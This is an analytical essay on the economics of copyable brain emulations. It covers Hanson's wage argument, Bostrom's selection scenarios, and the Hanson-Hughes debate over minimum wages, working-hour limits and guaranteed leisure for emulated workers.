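# Proposals to limit competition among copyable minds

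## Why copying drives wages to running costs, and what a remedy has to change

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. To do so, researchers would preserve a brain, scan it slice by slice, work out how its cells connect and how each one behaves, and run a model of the whole network on a computer. They would not need to understand the person's thinking, just as a programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing what every line does.

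*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation with the example of a language model trained on a diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. Human emulation still looks far off. According to the report, complete wiring diagrams exist for a roundworm and the fruit fly, but the largest human sample mapped down to single synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, and proofreaders have finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to spend five years collecting data for a model of the human brain.

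Emulated brains interest economists because they can be copied. An emulated brain's state is data, so an operator can copy it to a second computer while the first keeps running. The two minds are identical at first, then diverge as they have different experiences. The copy starts as a trained adult with the original's skills and memories. Its running cost is the cost of the hardware, energy, cooling and communication it needs. A subsistence wage covers the running cost and nothing more.

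Several writers have argued that employers who could copy workers would keep doing so until pay fell close to subsistence, and that the minds most willing to accept those terms would come to make up most of the workforce. Others have proposed ways to prevent this, from minimum wages to a world authority. Whether any of these could work depends on why pay would fall.

### The contract lawyer

The argument goes back to *If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994) ("upload" was then the usual word for an emulation). Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson asks whether she should agree.

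Plausibly yes, if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy can work as a contract lawyer, so the question comes down to income. Hanson gives the reasoning in words, but it fits on one line. Let *w* be the wage, *E* any wealth the copy starts with, *r* the interest rate, and *m* the lowest income at which she thinks the copy's life would be worth having. She agrees when

*w* + *rE* ≥ *m*

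*E* can be negative. If lawyers earn well above *m*, a lender can pay for the copy's hardware, and the copy can repay the debt and still be glad to exist, so copying can start without a rich patron. The lawyer's feelings about copies also change little. She may like their company and dislike competing with them for work, which moves her threshold up or down but doesn't remove it.

An emulated lawyer keeps making copies of herself as long as the going wage is above the lowest she would accept for a copy, and her copies, which reason as she does, do the same. Each new lawyer pushes the wage down a little. Suppose lawyers start out earning 100, most emulated lawyers would refuse to make a copy at any wage under 60, and a handful would agree at 12. In an ordinary labour market the handful would hardly affect the wage, because each has only so many hours to sell, but copying removes that limit.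 Most lawyers stop copying themselves when the wage reaches 60, while the handful continue until it approaches 12. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, most of the old ones have lost their work, and a large share of the profession descends from a few people.

Wages fall to running costs only if the handful compete with one another. A single willing lawyer could limit her copies and charge just under 60, and a small group might agree to do the same. Hanson says in a footnote that there must be enough willing people that they can't effectively conspire to keep wages high.

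Wages fall a little later in trades where no emulation has any training. If the wage in a trade exceeds an emulation's threshold by enough to repay the cost of learning the trade, a copy will borrow money and learn it. Every further copy then has the training at no extra cost. Hanson told Gizmodo that one could train a single emulation as a good lawyer and then make a billion copies. Other frictions slow the process. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so programmers would lose their jobs before janitors did. People learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, which takes time, and a large group of near-identical minds may do badly at work that needs varied thinking.

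Hanson (2016) roughly estimates in *The Age of Em* that once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs, and engineers have about 1,000 useful small adjustments to make to their minds, almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. A copy paid four times its running cost could in principle work a quarter of its life and pay for the rest, if competition allowed it. Talent would earn little extra. In a passage reprinted by Econlib, Hanson points out that the most skilled emulation can be as plentiful as any other, so employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today.

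There is also a formal version. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, takes a standard growth model in which output *Y* depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, ordinary computers *M* and all other capital *K*:

*Y* = *A L*<sup>α</sup> *K*<sup>β</sup> *M*<sup>γ</sup>, with *L* = *H* + *U*

Here *H* is human labour and *U* is the labour of machine minds that can stand in for humans, including emulations. While computers are expensive, *U* is zero and wages rise with output per head. Once a machine worker is worth building, investors put money into machine workers and ordinary computers until both earn the same return, which ties the wage to the price of computers. If computer prices halve every two years, so do wages. Meanwhile, on parameter values that Hanson chose to be conservative, output growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, so humans who own a fixed share of the capital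 can gain even as their wages collapse. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explores a similar threat to human pay from artificial intelligence in general.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions. Hardware must be cheap enough that an emulation's work is worth more than its running cost. Some capable originals must be willing to let their copies work for low pay. Entry must be free, meaning that no law or cartel stops anyone who can raise the money from making a copy. Hanson also assumes that emulations arrive before anyone can write software of human ability from scratch, so that employers still want emulated labour.

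James Hughes, a bioethicist, took the lack of regulation in this picture for a political preference and attacked it in his book *Citizen Cyborg*. In a 2006 email debate with Hughes, Hanson answered that economists usually model the simplest case first and add policies afterwards.

### How far pay can fall

Hanson describes two limits at which wages could stop falling. The first is set by values, when pay is so low that almost no capable emulation thinks a copy worth making. The second is set by subsistence, when cutting a copy's standard of living any further would reduce its output, and so its wage, by so much that it could not afford even the poorer life. The gap between the two could be wide. If emulations insisted on comfort and free time, they would stop copying themselves long before wages fell so low that they could barely pay for their hardware.

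With people's current values, wages would stop falling before they reached running costs, because few people who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence pay. Hanson acknowledges this, but he doubts that values would stay as they are.

As wages drop, minds that are reluctant to copy themselves stop doing so, and those still willing become most of the population. Copies inherit their original's values far more faithfully than children inherit their parents', so culture has less room to counter this shift. Lenders speed it up because they want to be repaid and so look for capable candidates with what Hanson calls "the most extreme and pliable values". He also raises the nastier possibility that someone might use drug-like modifications or even torture, rerunning a mind from the same starting point until something worked. He doesn't advocate this and suspects that ordinary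 human variety would make it unnecessary.

In the long run, selection favours the copy families (all the copies descended from one original) that get the best return on their wealth, including whatever they spend on leisure that makes them work better. Emulations who copied themselves for fun would multiply for a while and then run short of money, and those too reluctant to copy would shrink as a share of the whole. Selection therefore removes spending that doesn't pay for itself, rather than simply rewarding a taste for poverty. Attitudes to death would also shift towards those of people who see a copy's end as no worse than forgetting a party. In *The Age of Em*, most emulations are task copies, made for one short job and then ended or retired, and emulations work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day.

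The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2016, thought the portrait of recognisably human workers in Hanson's book was still too rosy. If employers can pick a tiny sample of humanity to copy, he asked, why wouldn't they pick the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life? If he is right, selection has a stronger effect than Hanson allows.

This has not happened to humans. Their wages have risen for two centuries, although Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would hold wages near subsistence. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why that record is poor evidence about copyable minds. Average income rises only while output grows faster than population, and two things have limited human population growth. First, a couple can have only about one child a year, and each child takes about 15 years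 to mature. Second, people in rich countries want far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom thinks this preference is left over from a world without contraception, and that selection would wear it down if technology and society stayed the same for long enough. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist group who reject birth control, have averaged nine children per woman. But human generations are long, and the economy has changed too quickly for selection to keep up.

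Copying removes the biological delay, so any emulation who wants more copies can make them immediately. A population of emulations could double in days, and no plausible economic growth keeps up with that for long. Bostrom notes that even settlers spreading through space at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, while unchecked copying is exponential.

### What kind of mind is left

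Hanson's argument is mainly about wages and population size. Bostrom examines the further effects of selection and describes two outcomes he would consider disasters however much the economy produced.

Bostrom calls the first scenario the Mindless Outsourcers. Emulations begin by copying themselves. Then engineers learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as its faculty for arithmetic or language, and connect them to other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and so earn more. An emulation starts by renting arithmetic when it does its accounts, then rents language, and finally hires an executive module to manage its assets and personal life. An emulation that keeps all these faculties in-house costs more than its rivals and loses ground. The end point may be an economy of intricate, highly capable systems with nobody conscious in any of them, a society that Bostrom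 calls, in a sense, "uninhabited".

He concedes that the most efficient bundle of faculties might be roughly the size of a human mind if the modules need fitting to each other, but he sees no good reason to rely on it. Hanson's scenario assumes that nobody can usefully rearrange an emulated brain beyond a limited set of tweaks. On that assumption, the outsourcers would come after the period Hanson describes.

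In the second outcome, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious but lose nearly everything people live for, including love, jokes, games, art, friendship and raising children. These tastes helped our ancestors reproduce, but there is no guarantee they will keep doing so. The fittest life might be constant repetitive labour, spent improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

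Bostrom takes seriously the idea that play could survive as a display of spare resources, as the peacock's tail has, but he doubts it. Many displays in nature serve sexual selection, and copying is asexual. Future minds might also let auditors inspect them directly, just as a bank already prefers account statements to a Rolex. Even a display that survived could be worthless in itself, like the Kwakiutl potlatch, at which rival chiefs destroyed their own wealth. These objections weaken the idea but don't rule it out, because he gives no way to estimate how much display a copying economy would still reward.

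Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for minds that are conscious and keep interests worth having for their own sake. They could lose by dying out or by becoming an ever smaller part of a growing whole. He regards the second as a disaster too, because the winners would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. Later in the same paper he qualifies this, saying that other kinds of mind could be a net benefit if they enlarged the total enough. On that view, a shrinking share is bad only when it leaves eudaemonic agents with less than they could otherwise have had. He argues that nobody has strong grounds for ruling out either outcome, though he does not predict them.

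### What a remedy can change

Three different harms are in play here, and they can come apart.

Poverty is the most familiar concern. A copy on a subsistence wage has nothing to spare, so if its work dries up it cannot pay for the hardware it runs on. This need not resemble human poverty, since emulations need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain, as Hanson points out, and he thinks such lives can be good. Biological humans also face poverty if they own no capital and nobody wants their labour.

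A copy can be overworked even if it has plenty of money, because selection favours minds that choose to work all the time, and higher pay doesn't change that choice. Value erosion is the loss, through competition, of traits and activities that people prize but that do not pay. It can be complete even where nobody is poor, as in the immensely wealthy world of the outsourcers. A minimum wage might therefore eliminate poverty without reducing overwork or value erosion.

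In their debate, Hanson and Hughes discussed most of the points where a remedy could act. Hughes wanted minimum wages, a 50-hour limit on the working week, a rule that emulations keep at least 30% of their computing cycles for themselves, a basic income, control over reproduction and, if the change came very fast, regulation to slow it down. Each of these measures acts on a different part of the lawyer's decision.

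A wage floor raises the price of labour by forbidding copies to work for less. Hanson replied that if pay must be far above the cost of creating an emulation, the vast majority of emulations will never exist, because employers won't create them. Hughes agreed, and compared this to school laws, which removed the economic reason for having children. So any rule that raises the price of copies' labour also reduces the number of copies, whether or not its supporters intend it to.

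Limits on hours cap how much of its runtime (the computing time on which it lives) a copy may sell, so its wages for working hours must also cover its idle hours. Income from sources other than work, whether a basic income or an endowment at creation, is *E* in the calculation. It lets a copy turn down bad terms, but it also makes copies acceptable at a lower wage, since *w* can fall as *E* rises. Promising income to every new copy may therefore increase the number created.

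Quotas and taxes on copying act directly on the number of copies. Hanson noted that a cap on the total could keep wages up while copies of the few people willing to be copied still filled every place under it. He argued that to prevent this selection too, a government would have to severely limit how many copies any one person could have. Hughes disagreed that this was the only way. He said society could set new selection pressures and encourage or require the traits it wanted to keep.

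Hughes favoured slowing a rapid transition to emulations because he thought it dangerous and undemocratic. Hanson had argued in 1994 that delay would backfire because hardware would keep getting cheaper, so the first few emulations could copy themselves faster, run faster, and take most of the jobs before anyone else had entered the market.

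## Minimum wages for emulated workers

Under a minimum wage for humans, some people whose work is worth less than the minimum end up unemployed. Most emulations in that position would never be created, because nobody would pay for the hardware to run a copy that no employer will hire at the legal wage. A minimum wage would therefore limit the number of copies even if the government set no cap.

If a government introduced a minimum wage after employers had filled their computers with low-paid emulated workers, most of those workers would lose their jobs and, unless they had savings, the money to keep running. The government would have to buy runtime for them, archive them or let them end.

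### How many workers would remain

Economists often assume that output *Y* depends on labour *L* and other capital *K*, such as buildings and machines, in this way:

*Y* = *K*<sup>a</sup> *L*<sup>1−a</sup>

Competing employers hire until the last worker adds just enough output to cover the wage *w*, so *w* = (1 − *a*)(*K*/*L*)<sup>*a*</sup>, where *K* is capital, *L* is the number of workers employed and *a* is capital's share of income. If *K* is fixed, employment varies as *w*<sup>−1/*a*</sup>. At the common value *a* = 1/3, employment varies as *w*<sup>−3</sup>, so a wage floor at ten times the unregulated wage leaves one worker in a thousand employed. Output varies as *L*<sup>2/3</sup>, so it falls to a hundredth of its unregulated level.

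If a billion copies would have worked without the minimum wage, a million work with it. Each earns ten times as much, but their combined pay is 99% lower. The owners of capital also lose 99% of their income, so they would have little reason to replace worn-out machines. *K* would then shrink, and employment would fall further.

The most important assumption is the elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which employment falls when wages rise by 1%, which is 3 in the formula above. A floor raises workers' combined pay if the elasticity is below 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is above 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, a floor that raised wages tenfold would leave about 32% of the workers employed, and their combined pay would be roughly triple the original total.

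Estimates for human workers are much closer to 0.5 than to 3. Lichter, Peichl and Siegloch (2014), in *The Own-Wage Elasticity of Labor Demand*, collected 1,334 estimates from 151 studies. Ignoring the minus sign, the average was 0.55 and the median 0.42, and 83% fell between 0 and 1. They also found signs that a preference for publishing expected results had inflated the figures, so the true response may be weaker. But most of the estimates hold output constant, so they omit jobs lost when higher costs make a firm produce less. The response was also larger for low-skilled workers and over longer periods.

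These estimates can't simply be extended to a tenfold wage rise across a whole economy. If workers originally received 67 out of an output of 100, and a share *s* of them keep their jobs, output is now at most 33 + 67*s*, because each worker who left had been adding at least the old wage. The remaining workers' wages total 670*s*. Employers can't pay out more than the economy produces, so *s* can't be above about 5.5%, whatever the production formula, as long as other capital stays fixed. An elasticity of 0.5 could hold throughout the tenfold rise only if emulations had initially received less than about a fifth of output, perhaps because most income went to the owners of land and machines.

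Evidence from human minimum wages may be a fair guide to the effects of a modest minimum wage for emulated workers. But in an economy that ran mainly on emulated labour, a tenfold minimum wage would remove nearly all the workers.

### Getting round the floor legally

If the law set a minimum wage for each copy per calendar year, an employer could legally run one copy at ten times human speed and get ten years of work for one year's minimum wage, paying extra only for hardware. To prevent this, the law would have to set a minimum rate for each hour that the copy experiences.

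Debt is harder to deal with. Suppose a copy costs $1 a year to run and the minimum wage is $10 a year. Whoever makes the copy can start it off with a debt that costs $9 a year in interest. The employer pays the legal wage, but the copy has only $1 to live on and the lender gets the other $9.

The minimum wage would still limit the number of jobs. But many possible copies would compete for each one, and lenders would favour those willing to take on the largest debts. Selection for minds that accept hard terms would therefore continue even if every employer obeyed the law. A government that wanted copies to keep their wages would also have to limit how much debt they have when they are created.

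### How high a floor could go

In his 2006 debate with Hanson, Hughes argued that wages depend on safety laws, taxes and minimum wages as well as on the supply of workers. He asked why population control would be the only way to raise emulations' pay when it wasn't the only way to raise human pay. Hanson replied that he knew about such policies and that his point about uncreated copies still held, which Hughes accepted. The comparison with human pay is weak because this year's wages hardly affect the number of human workers but would affect the number of copies.

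Hughes and Hanson disagreed about whether it matters that a high minimum wage would prevent some copies from being made. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so preventing a copy wrongs nobody. Hanson thought it good to create a life worth living, so he counted the prevented lives as a reason against a high minimum wage, though not necessarily a decisive one.

Hanson also doubted that any government could raise wages very far. A higher legal wage gives people more to gain by evading it and requires more intrusive monitoring. He found it hard to imagine rules that raised emulations' pay to more than ten times the unregulated level, or about $10 a year if that level was $1. The tenfold limit was a guess, and he gave no calculation to support it.

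Hanson pointed out that $10 a year is very little by today's standards. But a copy that costs $1 a year to run could cover that cost by working a tenth of the time, if someone would employ it part-time. Hughes could have accepted Hanson's limit and still raised copies well above subsistence, although they would remain far from the rough equality he wanted.

A floor set in dollars would also rise relative to the cost of running an emulation as computers got cheaper. If computer prices halved every two years, a $10 floor that began at ten times running costs would be 320 times running costs after a decade. By Hanson's reasoning, it would become unenforceable long before then. The government would need to tie the floor to hardware prices and keep lowering it as they fell.

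Hughes replied to the point about evasion by noting that people already break labor laws. Some employers pay cash to avoid the minimum wage, and slavery persists in many countries, but nobody concludes that governments should give up regulating work. He thought they should get better at it. In a democracy, enforcement is limited by what the public will pay for and how much intrusion it will tolerate, and he expected technology to make detection cheaper.

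Hughes gave the example of speeding. He broke the limit every day on his way to work in Connecticut and had received two tickets in ten years. Catching everyone with police cars would take about ten times as many officers, but trackers in cars could do it cheaply. Voters would then have to decide whether they wanted the limit, and he suspected they would raise it to 80 miles an hour. He admitted that democracies can also waste huge sums on enforcement and damage liberty in the process.

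The speeding example leaves open whether voters would accept that much surveillance of computers, which hold far more private information than driving records do. But it does show that Hanson's factor of ten would vary with the cost of detection and with how much intrusion the public would accept.

### Hidden workers

Hanson answered with the example of an emulation called John Smith, who wants to start a business that needs 10,000 employees. Hardware costs $1 a year for each worker, and the minimum wage is $100 a year. Hiring the workers legally would cost $1 million a year. If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself instead, he pays $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding the computers.

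If someone pays his own copies less than the minimum wage, they presumably won't complain. To catch him, Hanson said, officials might have to inspect every computer that could run emulations efficiently, or else work out how many people it must have taken to make any given product. They would also have to prevent "free wage zones", where the minimum did not apply. Hanson thought this would require global governance, and Hughes agreed.

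The lack of complaints would be a serious problem because governments now rely heavily on complaints. *Powers and Practices in Labor Standards Enforcement* (Galvin, Shepherd and colleagues, 2025) reports that most American states wait for workers to report underpayment. Even humans who know they have been cheated often don't complain. In a survey of 4,387 low-wage workers in three American cities, a fifth had suffered a serious violation without complaining, and 43% of those who had complained or tried to form a union faced illegal retaliation.

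Underpayment is common as a result. About 17% of low-wage American workers, or 4.2 million people, receive less than the minimum wage in a given year, and they lose on average a fifth of the pay they are owed. In Britain, the Resolution Foundation's *Labour Market Outlook Q1 2026* (2026) estimates that 445,000 jobs paid less than the minimum in 2025, or 22% of the jobs the minimum covers, up from 382,000 jobs a year earlier. The Low Pay Commission, which advises the British government on the minimum wage, warns that the survey behind such estimates probably counts some lawful pay as underpayment.

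Employers who break minimum-wage law run little risk of being caught. Galvin and colleagues cite a calculation by Stansbury that an American employer who cared only about money would find it worthwhile to obey the law only if the chance of detection by the federal labour department were at least 47% to 83%. A fast-food firm that breaks the law has about a 1.4% chance of being investigated in a given year. Most low-wage workers still get at least the minimum. Some would earn that much without the law, but plenty of employers evidently obey it for reasons other than fear of inspectors, which could lend some support to Hughes's position.

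In 2006 Ohio voters added mandatory triple damages for withheld wages to the state constitution, and minimum wage violations fell steeply. Then the governor told agencies to waive penalties for first-time offenders, and violations returned to their old level. Galvin and colleagues found that, across the country, violations fell only where states had strong laws and enforced them vigorously. Even then, they could detect no effect for some of the most vulnerable workers.

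John Smith has much more to gain than these employers, because he would save 99% of the wage, while a typical underpaid American loses 20%. If inspectors had a 1.4% chance of finding his computers each year, the fine would have to be more than $70 million to outweigh a yearly saving of $990,000. With a floor of $10 instead of $100, it would have to be more than about $6.4 million. As Hanson argued, the temptation grows with the gap between the floor and running costs. But it grows steadily, and this arithmetic gives no reason to expect enforcement to break down when the floor reaches ten times running costs.

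### Whether a floor would encourage slavery

Hanson's blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* considers copies who, unlike John Smith's, are unwilling to work. If an emulation costs $10 a year and the market wage is $100, many people would be tempted to copy emulations against their will into secret computers and torture them into working. Hanson thinks nobody could reliably find these copies without constantly inspecting everything that might contain a computer. He proposes letting wages fall close to subsistence, so that enslaving an emulation would save the owner almost nothing.

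He takes the argument from the economist Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom. *The Causes of Serfdom (and Slavery)* (2009), another blog post, connects that account to a hypothesis that the economist Evsey Domar presented in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) and published in a journal in 1970.

Domar wanted to know why Russian peasants, who were free before 1550, were serfs a century later. Moscow was fighting long wars and gave its soldiers land as pay, which they needed peasants to farm. Meanwhile, conquests along the Volga opened up better soil, and peasants left the old estates for it. With so much land available, landowners had to offer peasants nearly everything they could produce, which left the landowners almost nothing to live on. The government solved this problem by restricting and finally abolishing the peasants' right to move. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants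 and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, though any two of them can.

The same reasoning explains how slavery might end, and why slaves, in Domar's words, "become free provided they stay poor". As population grows and land runs short, wages fall towards subsistence. A free worker then costs little more than a slave and is probably less trouble.

He also gave a rule for when an owner gains by freeing a slave: the extra output of a free worker has to be greater than the extra cost of paying one. If a free copy produces $100 of work for the $100 wage in Hanson's numbers, a slave that costs $10 has to do only a tenth as much work to break even. If the free copy's wage and output were both $12, the slave would have to do five-sixths as much. This leaves out penalties and the cost of secrecy, both of which make slavery less attractive.

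Hanson's conclusion does not follow easily from this, because he expects wages to fall precisely because enough capable people would willingly let their copies work for subsistence. Someone prepared to break the law could secretly hire those people for about what a slave costs, and they would work without torture. A minimum wage would then create a large illegal trade in cheap, willing labour and give much less reason for slavery. Slaves would still appeal to someone who needed a rare skill when everyone who had it refused to work, or who feared that paid workers might talk.

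The historical evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. The Black Death reached England in 1348 and made labour scarce, as conquest did in Russia. By Domar's reasoning, English landowners should have tried to bring serfdom back, but it continued to decline. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* describes this as an apparent conflict between the theory and the facts.

Domar himself admitted that his hypothesis was of little use here. He suggested that the landowners were divided, because those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract other people's. He also wondered whether landowners had turned to sheep, which need few workers, but English wool exports fell by 27% between 1350 and 1400.

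*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2011) presents a model that allows for both cases. An employer decides how much to spend on force and offers the worker a contract. A worker who refuses gets *u* − *g*, where *u* is the value of the worker's best alternative and *g* is the harm the employer can do before the worker escapes. Force and hard work go together in the model because an employer who wants a lot of effort has to pay often for good results, and can pay less by making refusal worse.

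Scarce labour has two opposite effects on this bargain. It raises the price of what workers produce, so employers gain more from forcing them to work, but it also gives workers better alternatives, so they are harder to hold. Coercion increases only if the first effect is larger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western peasants had much better alternatives after the Black Death. In eastern Europe, where towns were few and weak and western buyers paid well for grain, serfdom grew harsher as the population fell.

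Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* supports Domar, using records from 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. More land per worker led to more coercion overall, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. These villages were already under serfdom, so the result is better evidence of how hard lords pressed their serfs than of whether serfdom would arise among free people.

For emulations, the most important factor in the model is whether workers can escape. Russian serfs often ran away, but a copy in a sealed computer can't, and if it can't send messages either, a high wage outside doesn't help it. Its owner can also make refusal as painful as they like at almost no cost. Domar argued that abundant land would produce free farmers, as in the American North, unless a government restricted workers' freedom. But he counted any organisation able to compel people as a government,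 even a single powerful landowner, and the owner of a secret computer would have at least that much power over the copies inside it.

The Black Death left surviving workers with more job offers, but a wage floor cuts the number of legal jobs, so an escaped copy might find nobody willing to hire it at $100. Having fewer legal workers also raises the price of goods, which makes hidden labour more valuable. In both respects, a floor looks more like the eastern European case than the western one.

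This makes Hanson's warning reasonable, but to remove the profit from slavery, his remedy would require every free copy to live on roughly what it costs to keep a slave. Even that might not end slavery. Domar noted that owners in a very poor society might keep slaves for prestige, or because a slave was more reliable than a hired worker. Owners of emulations would have another reason, since they could force a copy to work hours that no free worker would accept, at the same running cost.

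## Limits on working hours and guaranteed leisure

A wage floor still lets a copy work every waking hour, and Hughes wanted separate laws to prevent that. He argued that employers already prefer workers who put in long hours, stay perfectly loyal and never organise, and that they would use drugs and implants to get more of them. In his debate with Hanson, he proposed that nobody should work more than 50 hours a week, even if everyone took modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. He also wanted every emulation to spend at least 30% of its processor cycles on unpaid personal enrichment.

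Hughes offered these as quick examples in an email and didn't say how they fitted together. A copy that never slept and took off exactly 30% of its time would work 118 hours of a 168-hour week. If it slept eight hours a night and the sleep didn't count as enrichment, it would work about 62. The 50-hour limit is therefore stricter, but it still allows more work than is usual now. Full-time workers in rich countries average 35 to 42 hours, according to *Revisiting Keynes’ predictions about work and leisure*.

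Hanson expects emulations in a lightly regulated economy to work 12 hours a day, or 84 hours a week if they take no days off. Hughes's 50-hour limit would cut that by 34 hours. The 30% rule might change nothing if sleep counts as free time, because half of each day would already be free.

### What leisure would cost

An emulation costs about as much to run when it plays as when it works. Under the 30% rule, an employer who wants 70 working cycles has to pay for 100, so each working cycle costs 43% more (1/0.7) than if the copy worked nonstop. In general, reserving a share *s* for leisure multiplies the cost by 1/(1 − *s*). The 50-hour limit is more expensive. Each hour of work must cover the cost of 3.36 hours of runtime, 68% more than the two hours it covers in an 84-hour week.

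These costs are small next to a tenfold wage floor. If the elasticity of labour demand is 3, a 43% rise in cost cuts the labour that employers buy to about a third of its previous level. But because each copy does only 70% as much work, the number of copies falls by only about half. With an elasticity of 0.5, the number of copies would rise by about 20%, because employers would want nearly as much work and would need more copies to do it. Unlike a wage floor, a leisure rule can therefore increase the number of copies.

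The 30% rule also creates less temptation to cheat than a minimum wage would. Hanson's John Smith, who needs the work of 10,000 copies at $1 a year each, would have to run about 14,300 to comply with the rule. Cheating would save him roughly $4,300 a year, compared with $990,000 under a $100 minimum wage. Hiding his computers might cost him as much as he saved.

The discussion so far treats leisure only as lost output. *Labor, Leisure, and Law* (Kovvali and Masur 2025) criticises legal analysis for usually doing the same, by assuming that the goal is to maximise production and treating people's wish for leisure as a problem to solve. Hughes would accept the lost output for the sake of the time off.

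### Whether rest pays for itself

The real cost would be lower if rested copies worked better. A 43% gain in output per working hour would cancel it completely.

Some of the most useful evidence comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), John Pencavel analysed records of hours and output for workers who were mostly women. Up to about 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and people who worked 70 hours produced little more than people who worked 56. If emulations tired in the same way, employers would lose little by cutting a very long week to 50 hours, but any further cut would reduce output proportionally. It's hard to know whether they would, because making shells was physical work and emulations would have no muscles to tire.

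Schrager's *Why are we working less but still burned out?* describes a British study in which firms cut weekly hours by 20% and had much happier staff and no loss of revenue. If output also held steady, each remaining hour produced 25% more, which would reduce the extra cost of the 30% rule from 43% to 14%. But the firms had volunteered, and revenue depends on prices and customers as well as on how hard people work.

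Employers don't always grant rest even when they believe it benefits the business. Naked Capitalism's *Why We Have to Go Back to a 40-Hour Work Week* (2018), a polemical piece, says American business leaders agreed for most of the 20th century that weeks of more than 40 hours were wasteful and dangerous. Long hours came back anyway, as a way for staff to prove their commitment. Competition among emulations might correct such mistakes faster, since copy families that rested the right amount would earn more and multiply.

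### Hours on the clock and hours of experience

An emulation can experience far more or far less than an hour in each hour of clock time. Hanson expects running cost to be roughly proportional to speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. If a law gave every copy 12 hours off in each calendar day, an employer could obey it at almost no cost. The employer could run a copy at 1,000 times human speed for the working half of the day and at a thousandth of human speed for the other half. The copy would experience 12,000 hours of work, or more than 16 months, followed by 43 seconds of rest.

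A rule in cycles prevents this, because a minute of experience takes about the same number of cycles at any speed. It also lets copies run faster during leisure than during work, which is harmless but which a rule in clock time would forbid. Hanson expects them to do this in most cases. A copy that works for eight experienced hours at 1,000 times human speed finishes in 29 seconds. If it then takes three and a half hours off at 8,000 times human speed, it returns to work a second and a half later. It has had its full 30% of leisure in experienced time, but only 5% in clock time.

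Cycles can also be a misleading measure of leisure. An employer could run wasteful software that used most of the leisure allowance to draw scenery, while the copy experienced only a few minutes. A law would do better to guarantee experienced time and treat cycles as evidence of it. The 50-hour limit needs similar care, because an employer could pause a copy after 50 hours of work and restart it the following Monday, so that the copy experienced only work.

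### Fresh copies that never need a break

An employer does not have to wait for a tired emulation to recover, because it can load a version saved when the emulation was fresh. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes operators who would save an emulation's state regularly and find the point at which it performs best. For each short job, they would start a copy from that point, delete it when the job is done, and give the hardware to another fresh copy. If a job needs preparation, one copy would do the reading, and the operators would save its state afterward and start later copies from that state.

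Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three, but a task copy ends before it can use anything it learned. He says in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that a task copy usually lasts only a few hours.

The Economist's *The dangers of decision fatigue* describes research by Tobias Baer and Simone Schnall on credit officers who each assessed 46 requests a day to restructure loans. Tired people tend to choose whatever takes the least thought, which for these officers meant refusing. To avoid this, a bank with emulated officers could start a new copy for each request, so that every applicant met an officer as fresh as at the start of the day. Humans can be slow to recover. Full Fact's *Study does not find ‘short breaks induce mental exhaustion’* discusses a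 study in which short breaks did not prevent mental exhaustion, and 4.5 hours of rest did not fully reverse it.

Copying removes much of the economic case for leisure, because an employer can rest one emulation and then make any number of fresh workers from it. The evidence from munitions factories and four-day weeks therefore gives the employer a reason to rest the original but not its task copies. Copies that work on a project for months would still need rest.

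Task copies also get round both of Hughes's rules. If an original takes a week's holiday and then 1,000 copies of it each work for an hour and end, every copy remembers a week off and one hour of work, well within both limits. Yet leisure makes up only 14% of the total runtime, and less than 2% with 10,000 copies. A law would have to specify whether a holiday that happened once counts for everyone who remembers it.

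### Whose leisure to count

One answer is to count only the time since each copy's creation. Only the 30% rule could work this way, because the 50-hour limit has no effect on a copy that lasts an hour. Under the 30% rule, a task copy that worked for an hour would be owed about 26 minutes off before it ended. Some copies might value that time, and others might find it pointless or distressing. Employers would still use task copies, since the time off would add 43% to each copy's running time, which is less than the twofold or threefold saving from using them. If the law exempted short lives, employers would keep lives short enough to qualify.

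If a rule counted leisure across a whole copy family, one holiday could no longer cover thousands of workers, but the family could comply by having three members in ten never work and the other seven never rest. In his exchange with Hanson, Hughes was drawn to a similar arrangement. He said he would like to live in the world of David Brin's novel *Kiln People*, where he could send a copy to work and stay at home to read and cook, though he noted that Brin's copies, who last 48 hours, still agonise over whether they have a right to life. He didn't know whether a family should count as one very rich person or as a vast number of very poor ones, and suggested a legislature with one chamber for personalities and another for bodies. Hanson leaned towards treating copies separately, since they diverge quickly. On this view, a family that gave all the leisure to some members and all the work to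 the rest would be failing most of its members.

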